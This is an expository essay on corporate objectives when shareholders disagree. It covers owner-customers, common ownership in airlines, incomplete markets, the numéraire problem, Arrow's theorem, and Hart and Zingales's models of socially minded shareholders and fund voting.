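A shareholder who owns 1 per cent of the shares and never buys the product wants a price of $60, which brings her a dividend of $16. Another shareholder also owns 1 per cent of the shares, but buys 1 per cent of the output whatever the price. At $60, customers as a group get $800 more in value than they pay, because they would have paid nearly $100 for the first unit and just $60 for the last. This second shareholder gets $8 of that gain and a $16 dividend, or $24 in total. At $20, she gets no dividend, but the customers' gain rises to $3,200 and her part of it to $32, so she prefers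 this price even though the company makes no profit. The argument goes back to Farrell's *Owner-consumers and efficiency* (1985).

Most shareholders fall somewhere between these two. Let k be a shareholder's share of purchases divided by her share of profits. At a price P, her total gain is proportional to (P − 20)(100 − P) + k(100 − P)²/2, where the first term is profit and the second is her benefit as a customer. Her gain is greatest when P = (120 − 100k)/(2 − k). Her preferred price is therefore $60 when k is 0, $40 when k is two-thirds and $20 when k is 1. A shareholder whose k is a little above 1 would want the company to sell at a loss.

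In most large companies, k is probably close to zero for the shareholders with the most votes. A shareholder with a thousand times her neighbour's stake in a phone company does not buy a thousand times as many phones. The effect should matter most in customer-owned companies, such as cooperative shops.

The owners can also agree if the company charges a two-part tariff, which is a fee for the right to buy plus a price for each unit. A low unit price on its own benefits every customer, including those who own no shares, at the owners' expense. Kelsey and Milne show that all the owners will see an advantage in adding the fee. If there are 100 identical customers, the company can sell at $20 a unit and charge each of them a fee of up to $32. At the full fee, its profit doubles to $3,200. The investor who buys nothing gets $32 instead of $16, and the shareholder who is also a customer gets the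 $32 fee back as a dividend. Customers without shares lose the $8 gain they each had when the price was $60.

### Owners who also own the competitors

A shareholder may also care about prices because she owns shares in competing companies, which economists call common ownership. Suppose an airline can gain $10 million by cutting its fares on a route, mostly by taking passengers from a rival that will lose $15 million. An investor who holds shares only in the first airline wants the cut. An investor who cares only about money but holds 5 per cent of both airlines would gain $500,000 and lose $750,000, so she would not want the first airline to maximise its profit by making the cut.

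When its shareholders disagree, the airline's decision depends on who has influence over the company. *Corporate control under common ownership* (Vravosinos, 2025) examines the usual model, in which the manager maximises a weighted average of what the shareholders earn on all their holdings in the industry. This is equivalent to maximising the company's own profit plus each rival's profit multiplied by a "profit weight". A weight of 0 means that the company ignores the rival's profit, and a weight of 1 means that it behaves as though the two had merged. In the fare example, the airline will make the cut only if 10 − 15 × weight is positive, which requires a weight below two-thirds.

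*Common Ownership* (Ederer and Tecu, 2025) reports estimates of these weights for the large American companies in the S&P 500. The average weight that one company would place on another rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017, as big investment funds came to own larger shares of these companies. With those weights, the airline would have cut its fares in 1980 but not in 2017. But the estimates cover all pairs of companies in the index, most of which do not compete with each other. They are also calculated from shareholdings by assuming that the model is right, not by observing how companies behaved.

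Oddly, the model gives scattered shareholders almost no collective influence, even when they all want the same thing. The weight that airline A puts on airline B is found by multiplying each shareholder's influence over A by her stake in B, adding up the results, and dividing by the same sum calculated with stakes in A. Most researchers assume that influence is proportional to shares. Suppose one fund owns 10 per cent of each airline, and 9,000 small investors who own nothing else in the industry each have 0.01 per cent of A. The weight comes to about 0.99, so A is run almost entirely as the fund wants, although the fund owns only a tenth of its shares. Vravosinos proposes modelling the shareholders as bargaining with one another, which allows small shareholders to have some influence together.

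The best-known evidence comes from American airlines. In 2018 José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found that fares were higher on routes and in quarters with more common ownership. They measured common ownership with an index of market concentration that accounts for overlapping shareholders and is 10,000 for a monopoly. On the average route in 2014, the overlap added about 2,000 points. They also used a merger of two asset managers, which increased common ownership for reasons unrelated to air fares, to check that high fares were not attracting the investors. A similar study of American banks found that depositors got lower interest rates where common ownership was higher.

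Critics object that the index depends on the airlines' market shares, which depend partly on fares, so fares and the index may move together even if ownership has no effect. Some re-examinations of the airline data concluded that this explains the whole result, but a later study that used a different method to avoid the problem again found higher fares. Reviewers of the literature also disagree. Ederer and Tecu emphasise the studies that find harm to competition, while *A Critical Review of the Common Ownership Literature* (Gerardi, Lowry and Schenone, 2023) concludes that the newest and most credible studies offer relatively little evidence of it. Both reviews involve participants in the airline dispute, as Tecu worked on the original study and Gerardi and Schenone worked on one of the main rebuttals.

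Gerardi and colleagues also doubt that the largest funds would want less competition. In early 2022 Vanguard held about $30 billion of Exxon and $27 billion of Chevron, but it also held $2.7 billion of Delta and far larger stakes in Apple and Microsoft. If the oil companies stopped competing, airlines would pay more for fuel. When high prices in one industry reduce profits in others, an investor who owns part of every industry bears those losses too.

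In *Oligopoly, Macroeconomic Performance, and Competition Policy*, Azar and Vives (2018) modelled the effects of common ownership on a whole economy. In their model, more common ownership reduces employment and wages if there is only one industry, but can increase them if there are several, because each company takes some account of how its expansion benefits the others. In *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar and Vives (2025) found that airline fares rose with common ownership inside the industry and fell with common ownership across industries. Common ownership by the three biggest fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, was associated with lower fares. These are correlations, but they fit the theory better than the simple claim that index funds raise all prices.

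Gerardi and colleagues also object that models of common ownership violate the Fisher separation theorem. This objection is weak because the theorem assumes that companies have no power over prices, and a few airlines competing on a route do have some. Their doubt about whether managers know or follow what diversified shareholders want is more serious, but it concerns how companies behave rather than what shareholders want. An investor with equal stakes in two rivals still has no financial reason to want one to gain $10 million by costing the other $15 million. Azar describes the general difficulty as a trilemma, in which an economy cannot have fully diversified investors, managers who do exactly what their shareholders want, and perfect competition all at once.

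### Risks that nobody can trade

The third condition was complete markets. Markets are incomplete when people cannot trade some future risks, so that some outcomes have no market price. Shareholders may then disagree about which plan is most profitable even if they have the same information and the company is too small to affect any price.

Suppose a company has $40,000 to spend on goods to sell this summer. It can buy irrigation pumps, which will bring in $120,000 if the summer is dry and nothing if it is wet, or tarpaulins, which will bring in $100,000 if the summer is wet and nothing if it is dry. One of its two owners is a farmer whose crops fail in dry summers, when she will badly need money. To her, a dollar paid in a dry summer is worth 60 cents today, and a dollar paid in a wet one is worth 30 cents. The other owner runs a beach café that loses its customers when it rains, and his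 figures are the reverse. Both can use a bank, where 90 cents today buys a guaranteed dollar after the summer, but nobody sells insurance against the weather. The company's shares are a poor substitute for such insurance, because their value depends on much besides rain.

| Value of the plan minus its cost | To the farmer | To the café owner | Average with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps | $32,000 | −$4,000 | $14,000 |
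| Tarpaulins | −$10,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |

Someone told to choose the plan with the higher profit could not do it, because neither plan has a market value from which to subtract its cost. The only relevant price is the bank's, which implies that a dry-summer dollar and a wet-summer dollar are together worth 90 cents. The farmer's values of 60 and 30 cents add up to that, and so do the café owner's 30 and 60. Zierhut and Hara show that this is general. In complete markets, exactly one set of prices for future outcomes fits what people can observe. In incomplete markets, infinitely many sets fit, and they all give the same value to whatever people already trade but different values to other plans.

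A market in weather insurance would remove the disagreement. Suppose anyone could buy or sell a contract that pays a dollar if the summer is dry for 50 cents, and one that pays a dollar if it is wet for 40 cents. The pumps would then be worth $60,000 and the tarpaulins $40,000, and even the café owner would vote for the pumps. He could sell his half of the pump proceeds in advance for $30,000 and use the money to buy $75,000 of income in a wet summer, compared with only $50,000 from his half of the tarpaulin proceeds.

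Without such a market, the owners might still agree by paying each other. If the company is about to buy tarpaulins, a switch to pumps is worth $21,000 to the farmer, who has half the shares, and costs the café owner $12,000. If the farmer pays the café owner $15,000 to agree, they both gain. Whether shareholders are "unanimous" therefore depends partly on whether such payments are possible. It also depends on when they are asked, since people buy and sell shares, and a plan can change the share price. Zierhut and Hara sort the definitions of unanimity in the literature into four types.

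| Criterion | Whose view counts | What the plan must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-post individual | Those who hold shares after trading has closed | None of them would change it if she alone could decide |
| Ex-post group | Those who hold shares after trading has closed | No change, even with side payments, would benefit all of them |
| Ex-ante individual | The original shareholders, who foresee how the plan will affect prices | None of them would change it if she alone could decide |
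| Ex-ante group | The original shareholders, who foresee how the plan will affect prices | No change, even with side payments, would benefit all of them |

A shareholder who is about to sell has different interests from one who plans to keep her shares. Grossman and Stiglitz separate a plan's effect on a shareholder's wealth, through the share price, from its effect on what she can consume. They imagine a country with one carmaker, which can make all its cars blue or all of them pink. More people like blue, so making blue cars would make the company more valuable. A shareholder who loves pink cars may still vote for pink, because if the company makes blue ones she cannot buy a pink one at any price. If she were selling all her shares and had no plans to drive, she would vote for blue. Similarly, the farmer cares about dry summers as an owner only while she plans to keep her shares.

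The ex-post group criterion is the easiest to meet. Jacques Drèze proposed in 1974 that a company should add up what each plan is worth to its final shareholders, weighted by their shares, and choose the plan with the highest total. With equal shares, the rule selects the pumps, as the last column of the first table shows. If the farmer ends up with 20 per cent of the shares and the café owner with 80, and their valuations stay the same, the rule selects the tarpaulins, whose total is $14,000 against $3,200 for the pumps. A company that follows this rule maximises a weighted sum of private opinions, which depends on who the shareholders are and how much each owns. In some economies, no plan satisfies the rule once share trading is taken into account.

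In 1979 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed using the original shareholders' weights instead. If the farmer owned half the company when the board decided and only later sold down to 20 per cent, their rule would select the pumps. They reasoned that the manager works for the people who own the company when she makes the choice. For the rule to work, they assumed that each shareholder expects the market to value an untraded plan just as that shareholder does. The farmer thinks the market would pay $72,000 for the income from the pumps and the café owner thinks $36,000, so at least one of them must be wrong. Zierhut and Hara report an example by Egbert and Hildegard Dierker in which a company follows the rule and, because the original shareholders are mistaken about prices, chooses a plan that leaves all of them worse off than a different plan with suitable side payments would.

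Profit regains a clear meaning when people can reproduce the returns from every plan by combining assets they already trade. Economists call this condition spanning. A company that grows wheat, for example, can use the price of wheat futures to value most of its plans. Spanning also holds for a company that can change only the scale of its business, so that doubling its investment multiplies its returns by the same factor in good times and bad. If the company sold only pumps, the farmer and the café owner could not disagree over whether it should make pumps or tarpaulins. With spanning, maximum profit meets both ex-post criteria. It meets the ex-ante individual criterion only if the company's choices also leave market prices unchanged.

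Hart showed in 1979 that in a big enough economy, under some strong assumptions, all the original shareholders want the company to maximise its market value. He added that they may still disagree about which plan would do so, because without spanning they have to guess at some of the prices. The café owner, for example, can sincerely support maximising value and still vote for tarpaulins.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Grossman and Stiglitz observe that shareholder meetings would be redundant if shareholders always agreed. They point out that voting shares often sell at a different price from non-voting shares and that shareholders fight over takeovers, and they conclude that the theory of unanimous value-maximisation is "empirically false". Some of those fights may have other causes, such as distrust of the managers, so they are stronger evidence that shareholders disagree than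 that untraded risks cause the disagreement.

### Profit counted in bread and profit counted in wine

Profit can be ambiguous even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose a company is so large that its plans change the rate at which people exchange bread for wine. Under plan A it makes a profit worth 10 loaves, and a loaf trades for 1 bottle of wine. Under plan B it makes a profit worth 8 loaves, and a loaf trades for 2 bottles.

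| | Profit in loaves | Profit in bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 10 |
| Plan B | 8 | 16 |

Economists usually pick one good, the numéraire, and state all other prices in terms of it. If a company cannot affect prices, the choice of numéraire doesn't change which plan has the highest profit, because the exchange rate between any two goods is the same under every plan. If the company can affect prices, the choice may change which plan comes out ahead. For example, one plan may have the highest profit measured in bread, and another the highest measured in wine. Jean Gabszewicz and Jean-Philippe Vial identified this problem in 1972.

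Measuring profit in money and adjusting for inflation doesn't remove the difficulty, because the adjustment requires a standard basket of goods, and the choice of basket can change which plan is more profitable. If the basket is one loaf and one bottle, the profit from plan A buys 5 baskets and the profit from plan B buys 5⅓. If it is three loaves and one bottle, plan A buys 2½ and plan B about 2.3. A shareholder who eats a lot of bread and one who drinks a lot of wine can therefore each correctly calculate that their preferred plan is the more profitable one.

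In *Objectives of an Imperfectly Competitive Firm*, Dierker, Dierker and Grodal (2000) suggest using the basket that the shareholders actually buy. A plan maximises their "real wealth" if no other plan would let them, as a group, afford what they buy under this one and have something left over. Suppose that the profit is their only income, and that it is worth 10 loaves under plan A and 8 under plan B. Under plan A they would buy 5 loaves and 5 bottles. Plan A fails the test because the same goods would cost only 7½ loaves under plan B. Under plan B they would buy 4 loaves and 8 bottles. Plan B passes because these goods would cost 12 loaves at plan A's prices, which is more than the shareholders would have.

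The advantage of this method is that the company needs to know only what its shareholders buy, not how much they enjoy it. But there may be no plan that passes, and even if there is one, some shareholders may prefer another. Dierker and colleagues think that maximising ordinary profit, measured in the numéraire, is justified only if the shareholders neither own nor consume the company's product. Azar and Vives avoid the choice of numéraire in a different way, by having the company maximise a weighted average of its shareholders' satisfaction instead of profit.

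For most companies the problem is tiny. A single bakery, for example, does not affect the price of wine. Azar and Vives cite Samsung and Hyundai as large relative to South Korea's economy, but note that neither General Motors nor Walmart has ever employed more than 1 per cent of American workers. The problem might be more serious for a company that dominates a town's labour market than its size in the national economy suggests.

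### Whether a vote can supply an aim

When shareholders disagree, voting can give their company incoherent preferences even if each shareholder's own preferences are coherent. Suppose three people with equal shares have to choose whether their company should expand, stay the same or sell its business. The first ranks the options in that order. The second ranks staying the same first, then selling, then expanding. The third ranks selling first, then expanding, then staying the same. By two votes to one, they prefer expanding to staying the same, staying the same to selling, and selling to expanding. Whoever decided the order of the votes could therefore decide the result.

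Milne's 1981 paper treats the choice of a company's objective as a problem of this kind and applies Kenneth Arrow's theorem to it. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking. The group ranking has to cover every pair of options and be transitive, which means that if it places expanding above staying and staying above selling, it also places expanding above selling. He proved that no rule can do this and also meet all of these conditions:

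- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings the shareholders happen to have.
- Pareto: if every shareholder prefers one plan to another, so does the company.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the company's ranking of two plans depends only on how the shareholders rank those two.
- No dictator: there is no shareholder whose strict preferences always become the company's, whatever the others want.

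Giving more votes to people with more shares does not avoid Arrow's theorem, because the theorem does not require the rule to treat everyone equally. So when the Fisher conditions fail, no general method can meet Arrow's conditions and turn whatever the shareholders want into an objective for the company to maximise. Particular groups of shareholders may still have preferences compatible enough to be combined into one.

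Shareholders who meet the Fisher conditions are one such group. They all rank plans by market value, so any sensible rule will reproduce their shared ranking. Another is a group whose options lie along a line, where each shareholder likes a plan less the further it is from her favourite. Suppose the monopoly described earlier has three equal shareholders, whose favourite prices are $60, $40 and $20. A price of $40 beats any other price by at least two votes to one, so the shareholder in the middle decides. The company then has a consistent policy, but its profit is $1,200, which is $400 below the maximum.

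A company may also have a dictator in Arrow's sense, such as a shareholder with 51 per cent of the votes. That would be objectionable in politics, but it is quite ordinary in a company. The company can then consistently pursue whatever she wants, whether that is maximum profit or running a newspaper that supports her friends.

Kelsey and Milne note that Arrow's requirement is stricter than a company needs. To choose a plan, a company does not have to rank all the plans it rejects, as long as its preferences never form a cycle. One rule with this property is to change the current plan only when the change benefits somebody and harms nobody. But without side payments this rule does not settle the choice between pumps and tarpaulins, and it favours whatever the company is already doing. *Majority Choice and the Objective Function of the Firm Under Uncertainty* offers a more decisive result for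 incomplete markets, that there is always some plan which a majority of the original shareholders will approve. This gives the company an aim, though the minority may still object.

Kelsey and Milne also cite the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who argues that the people who control an organisation tend to want similar things, whether it is an investor-controlled company, a cooperative or a non-profit. If he is right, cycles like the one above may be rare. But what similar owners agree on depends on who they are. If the monopoly's customers owned it in proportion to what they bought, they would all vote for a price of $20.

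## What if shareholders care about more than money?

In the cases so far, shareholders wanted something other than maximum profit because the company's conduct affected their own air, purchases or risks. Many people also care about harm to strangers, so they pay extra for fair-trade coffee or an electric car. In 2017 Hart and Zingales built a model of what such people would want from a company they own.

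### A clean plan and a dirty plan

The company in the model chooses between a clean plan and a dirty one. The dirty plan earns more but does damage, measured in money, to people who own no shares. Each shareholder puts a weight λ on that damage. A shareholder whose λ is 0 ignores the damage, and one whose λ is 1 minds a dollar of damage to others as much as a dollar lost from the company's profit.

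Suppose a shareholder owns a fraction α of the company. The clean plan is worth α × (clean profit) to her. When she votes, she values the dirty plan at α × (dirty profit − λ × damage), because she takes responsibility for a part of the damage that matches her part of the company. Since α multiplies both sides, it cancels, and she votes for the clean plan if

λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / damage.

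In their example, the clean plan earns 100 (in millions of dollars, say) and does no damage, while the dirty plan earns 150 and does damage of 60. Choosing the clean plan gives up 50 of profit to avoid 60 of damage, so a shareholder votes for it only if her λ exceeds 5/6, which is a demanding threshold. A shareholder with a λ of 0.8 values the dirty plan at 150 − 0.8 × 60 = 102, compared with 100 for the clean plan, so she votes for the dirty plan even though the clean plan is better by 10 for everyone taken together. If the damage were 200, any λ above 1/4 would be enough for her to choose the clean plan.

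Hart and Zingales assume that a shareholder votes as though her vote alone will settle the result, because otherwise it makes no difference. They also assume that she cares about the damage only when making a decision she feels responsible for. They compare her to a person who picks up a wrapper she dropped but walks past other people's. She will therefore pay full price for shares in a dirty company if she had no part in choosing its plan. If she votes for the clean plan, she ends up poorer and gets no satisfaction in return, so in Sen's terms her vote is an act of commitment.

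### Why charity differs from pollution

Friedman's supporters reply that the company should earn as much as it can, and that shareholders who care about the environment can spend their larger dividends on it. The Fisher separation theorem uses similar reasoning.

For charity, the model's result matches Friedman's view. Suppose the "clean" plan is to give 50 of profit to a charity that uses it to prevent 50 of damage. The threshold for λ is 50/50, or 1. Nobody's λ is higher than 1, so nobody votes for the gift. Any shareholder who wants to give can do it herself. Hart and Zingales call this kind of harm separable from the business of making money.

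Much of the harm companies do is not separable. Suppose a company could avoid 60 of damage by giving up 50 of profit, but cleaning it all up afterwards would cost 300. If the shareholders take the extra 50 and spend all of it on cleaning up, they remove only a sixth of the damage. They would have done better to stop the company from causing it. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines of the sort used in mass killings. A shareholder could give her dividend to a gun-control campaign, but refusing to sell the magazines may well do more good for the money.

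*The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) adds cases in which a company has influence that its shareholders lack. In 2015 the Indianapolis company Angie's List cancelled a $40 million expansion of its headquarters in protest against a religious-freedom law that opponents thought was aimed at LGBT people. Legislators then amended the law. Shareholders writing separate letters could not have made the same threat.

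Hart and Zingales have also become less sure that purely charitable gifts should be kept off the shareholder ballot. People who give on their own tend to give too little, because each ignores the satisfaction that her gift brings to everyone else who cares about the cause. If shareholders vote for the company to give, they all have to contribute. But a founder could get a similar result by setting up a separate charitable foundation, so they still think it reasonable to keep such gifts off the ballot.

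Friedman's supporters can also say that governments should deal with the harm. If a government charged the company 60 for its damage, the dirty plan would earn only 90, and a company that cared only about profit would choose the clean one. Where governments do this well, shareholders don't need to vote. Hart and Zingales doubt that governments often do it well, and they point out that some aims, such as treating workers with dignity, are very hard to write into a regulation.

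### Why shareholders sell to a bidder they would vote against

Suppose every shareholder has a λ of 0.9. Investors expect the company to choose the clean plan, so its shares are worth 100 in total. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any number of shares at a price that values the whole company at 120. He announces that if he gets more than half, he will force out the remaining shareholders at a valuation of 110.

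A small shareholder does better by selling, whatever the others do. If the bid fails, she has sold at 120 and can buy her shares back at 100. If it succeeds, she gets 120 instead of 110. Her few shares are very unlikely to decide the outcome, so she barely feels responsible for it and her conscience does not stop her. All the other shareholders reason the same way. The bidder buys the company for 120, switches it to the dirty plan and makes 30, even though everyone who sold to him would have voted against the switch. Hart and Zingales call this tendency amoral drift.

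Nobody has the same incentive to buy a dirty company and clean it up. The shareholders will not sell for less than the 150 their shares are worth, and the company will be worth only 100 once it is clean, so the buyer loses 50. Even people who want it cleaned up would prefer somebody else to pay. In the model, a buyer feels no guilt about pollution she is not yet responsible for and no satisfaction from ending it, so nothing offsets her loss. In David Baron's 2007 model, by contrast, people do get a warm glow from giving, and public-spirited bidders buy dirty companies.

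Hart and Zingales test their result against two other kinds of shareholder. The first feels guilty about harm she fails to prevent as well as harm she causes, in proportion to the shares she already owns. In the example, she would bid for the dirty company only if she already owned more than 5/6 of it, even with a λ of 1. The second follows Immanuel Kant and acts only as she could want everyone to act. She would refuse to sell unless the gain to shareholders exceeded λ × damage. With a λ of 0.9, λ × damage is 54, so the bidder would have to offer more than 154 for a company that can earn him only 150. Hart and Zingales set this possibility aside because a population of Kantians would never shirk at work or sell an overpriced car. That is a good reason to doubt that all shareholders are Kantians, but a few might be.

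American law has weakened the drift. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large companies, have made it very difficult for a successful bidder to force out the remaining shareholders at a price well below the original offer. If both prices are 120, a shareholder who expects the bid to succeed loses nothing by refusing to sell. Many boards can also use a "poison pill", which makes a hostile takeover ruinously expensive, so in practice a bidder must first win a shareholder vote. Activist investors, who buy a small stake and campaign for change, also need other shareholders' votes. Hart and Zingales think some drift remains because many directors and fund managers believe, mistakenly in their view, that they have a legal duty to pursue the highest share price.

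### Voting compared with selling

Investors who dislike what a company does often sell its shares. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares this with keeping the shares and voting. It also drops the earlier model's assumption that a shareholder counts only her own fraction of the damage. Instead, she gives weight λ to the decision's whole effect on everybody else, including the money that other shareholders lose.

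This makes a great difference to small shareholders, as the example of 100, 150 and 60 shows.

| Her share of the company | What the clean plan costs her | Net gain to everyone else | λ needed to vote clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 60 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 10.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 10.005 | 0.0005 |

A shareholder with a smaller stake loses less money by voting for the clean plan. If most shareholders have tiny holdings and a λ even slightly above zero, they will vote for it whenever it leaves people better off overall.

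Broccardo and colleagues apply this to the chemical company DuPont's choice in 1984 between burning the toxic substance PFOA and releasing it into the Ohio River. Burning it would have cost $19 million, and the pollution did about $350 million of damage. The Bronfman family owned roughly 20 per cent of DuPont. Burning the waste would have cost them $3.8 million and brought everyone else a net gain of about $335 million, so they would have favoured it if their λ had been a little over 0.01. The calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family had any part in the decision. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market would have lost 19 cents if DuPont had burned the waste. When a company harms outsiders, a large shareholder has the most to gain from the harm, even though economists usually welcome large shareholders because they monitor managers.

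Selling works less directly. If enough investors refuse to hold shares in dirty companies, the price of those shares falls, and managers who want a high share price may clean up. But the lower price attracts buyers who do not mind owning dirty companies, and they push it back up. With DuPont's figures, if no investor has a λ of at least 0.04, nobody gains by selling and no company cleans up. An investor who sells is also tempted to cheat. Once a company has cleaned up in response, its shares cost the same as those of a dirty company that earns more, so she could quietly switch to the dirty company. Broccardo and colleagues cite research that found that the campaign to sell investments in apartheid South Africa had no effect on the share prices of South African companies.

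Voting has weaknesses too. If most shareholders have a λ of zero, voting achieves nothing, while a determined minority may still achieve something by selling their shares. Voters may also count the damage they prevent but ignore the cost to other shareholders. Someone who owns 0.01 per cent of a company and thinks this way could vote for it to spend 50 to prevent damage of 30, because she would pay so little of the 50 herself. Campaigns to sell shares can also change people's minds, because newspapers report each famous institution that joins, whereas they cover a shareholder vote for only a day or two.

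### When shareholders disagree

Hart and Zingales consider a vote among three equal owners of Costco, the American retailer, on whether to stop using antibiotics in raising chickens. Stopping would cost the company 120, or 40 per owner, and reduce a risk to human health, a benefit worth 180. For each owner, the net gain to everyone else is 100, because the other two owners lose 80 between them. She therefore votes to stop if λ, the weight she gives to others' gains relative to her own, is above 0.4.

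If the three owners have λs of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the vote to stop passes by two to one. Each winner values the result at −40 + 50 = 10, while the third owner loses 40, so the winners could not compensate him and still come out ahead. If the λs are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, the vote fails, even though the third owner values stopping at 50 and could have compensated the other two with 10 each. A majority vote is therefore only a rough guide to shareholder welfare. Hart and Zingales accept this, but they prefer voting to a system of payments because shareholders would have reason to misreport how much they care if money depended on their answers.

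The owner who lost 40 can repeat Friedman's complaint that other people are taxing him for their causes. Hart and Zingales answer that no neutral policy exists. If the company goes on using antibiotics, the owners who object suffer a harm they did not choose. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks profit is a neutral default, but it does not show that a company can find a common purpose among people who disagree deeply. Some shareholders of a company that sells an abortion pill may think the pill does great good, and others may think it does great harm, so they disagree even about whether the damage in the model is positive or negative. In their 2017 article, Hart and Zingales concede that maximising market value might be the best practical aim if shareholders' social views differ enough, and say only that nobody has shown that the views differ that much.

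Managers might also abuse a broader aim. An executive told to maximise profit has to explain a bad year, but one told to serve everything the shareholders care about can describe a pet project, or plain failure, as a service to their values. Friedman worried about this. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* (2017), a shareholder vote solves the problem, because managers would no longer choose the social aim by themselves, and shareholders who cared only about profit could reject it.

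Voting works for a few large decisions that a ballot paper can describe, such as whether to sell a certain product. It works less well for the hundreds of smaller decisions that managers make between votes. Managers also know more than shareholders about what each option would cost, as Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge, and can present the figures to suit themselves. Hart and Zingales would limit management's use of company money to campaign in such votes. They would also make the results binding, since American boards are generally free to ignore shareholder proposals that pass.

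### How much investors will pay

The model predicts what a shareholder with a given λ will do, but not what λs people have. Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2025), in *The moral preferences of investors*, tried to measure something close to this with real money. They recruited people online and kept the 832 who passed a quiz on the rules. Each participant had $2 to bid with and chose a charity, for which the experimenters set aside $1. Participants then bid for a share in each of three invented companies. One gave part of its profit to the charity, another took money from the charity and paid it to its shareholders, and the third did neither. The experimenters drew a price at random and sold the share to anyone who had bid more than that price. Under this rule, nobody gains by bidding more or less than a share is worth to her.

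In the main version, the charity gained or lost the money whether or not the participant bought the share. Participants still bid 37 cents more for each extra dollar that went to the charity. They bid only 61 cents more for each extra dollar they would receive themselves, which suggests that they did not pay full attention to the amounts. After correcting for this, Bonnefon and colleagues estimate that participants valued a dollar for the charity at about 61 cents of their own money.

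In another version, the charity gained or lost money only if the participant bought the share. People who care about the effects of their choices should have responded more strongly here. Participants' bids rose by 55 cents for each dollar to the charity, compared with 37 cents in the earlier version, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that investors want to own companies that match their values, but find no evidence that investors care whether buying the shares changes anything. The estimate still rose by almost half, so there may be a moderate effect that a larger experiment would detect.

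These results contradict Hart and Zingales's assumption that people will pay full price for shares in a dirty company as long as they are not responsible for its conduct. The rest of their argument is less affected. Someone who dislikes owning part of a dirty company has no reason to turn down the bidder in the takeover story, because selling her shares ends her ownership. If every shareholder's λ were 61 cents in the dollar, they would vote for the dirty plan under the 2017 model, where the threshold is 5/6, and for the clean plan under the 2022 model if their holdings were small.

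The results also support Friedman's view of charity fairly well, since a person who values a donated dollar at 61 cents would rather have the dollar. But being able to donate directly did not make participants bid any less for generous companies. Friedman's argument suggests they should treat their own giving as a replacement for the company's, and they did not seem to do so.

The sums were small, though multiplying them by five made no difference, and the participants were buying shares rather than voting. There is also some evidence from ordinary investing. Arno Riedl and Paul Smeets compared individuals' investments with their behaviour in an experiment. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, they found that people with stronger social preferences were more willing to choose responsible funds and pay higher fees for them. Broccardo and colleagues cite that study and a later one by Rob Bauer,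 Tobias Ruof and Smeets as finding a preference for responsible investment even when it meant lower expected returns.

Owners who fully control a company can act on their preferences without a vote. Hart and Zingales cite one study finding that privately held wine producers gave up some profit to serve their main owners' tastes, and another finding that privately held companies curbed pollution more than publicly traded ones. We would expect these results if amoral drift affects companies with many scattered shareholders, though private companies may differ from public ones in other ways.

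### Whether the votes are the investors' own

Shareholder support for environmental and social proposals rose quickly for a few years. According to Broccardo and colleagues, 3 per cent of such proposals won a majority in 2016, 12 per cent in 2020, and 20 per cent in the first half of 2021. In 2021, 81 per cent of DuPont's shareholders voted for a report on its plastic pollution, and 64 per cent of ExxonMobil's voted for a report on whether its lobbying fitted international climate goals. Hart and Zingales argue that shareholders who cared only about market value would not vote this way.

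The votes are weaker evidence than they appear. A report costs a company little, and an investor who cares only about money may want to read it. Votes on proposals to give up profit by changing what a company makes or sells would be a better test, but companies could often keep these proposals off the ballot as "ordinary business". Walmart did this when Trinity Church, one of its shareholders, asked the board to oversee the sale of dangerous products. Hart and Zingales report that large American companies received 2,410 social and environmental proposals between 2010 and 2019 and excluded 19 per cent of them.

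Most of the votes also come from fund managers, who vote on behalf of the people whose money they invest. In *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026) calculate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held about 22 per cent of the typical large American company in 2025, up from 7 per cent in 2000. In 2024 they cast about 29 per cent of the votes at a typical meeting. Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, wrote in 2020 that the firm would be more willing to vote against boards that made too little progress on sustainability. In 2023, when Republican officials were attacking BlackRock for pursuing a climate agenda, he wrote that it was "not our place to be telling companies what to do". A change of policy at one such firm can decide many votes without any saver changing her mind, so the 2021 results are a poor guide to what savers wanted then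 or how later votes would go.

BlackRock and other managers now let some investors choose how the fund votes their shares. ECGI's *The investor as citizen in a changing capitalist order* says these "voting choice" programmes work for institutions but hardly reach individuals, and that only 11 per cent of individual investors vote the shares they hold. Hart and colleagues expect the programmes to fail. They predict that most people will not bother to choose, so the fund manager will keep their votes. They expect those who do choose to pick from a short list of policies written by proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how to vote, which would pass the power to the advisers.

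This is also a problem for the earlier models, which leave out the effort of voting. An investor may be willing to give up 19 cents to spare other people $331 million of harm but unwilling to spend ten minutes reading about it, let alone do the same for the hundreds of companies in her fund. Hart and colleagues propose that each fund select some of its investors at random, as courts select jurors, to study an issue and decide how the fund should vote. ECGI gives the size of such an assembly as 100 to 150 people. A Dutch pension fund has already tried something similar.

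### Whether every preference should count

In 2017 Hart and Zingales suggested that directors could ask investors whether they would give up some of their return to avoid selling tobacco to children. Santiago Mejia, a professor at Fordham University, thinks nobody should put this question to a vote. He argues that it would be wrong for shareholders to sell tobacco to children themselves. Executives act on shareholders' behalf, and people cannot make a wrongful act permissible by appointing someone else to do it. He concludes that executives should satisfy only shareholders' ethically permissible preferences.

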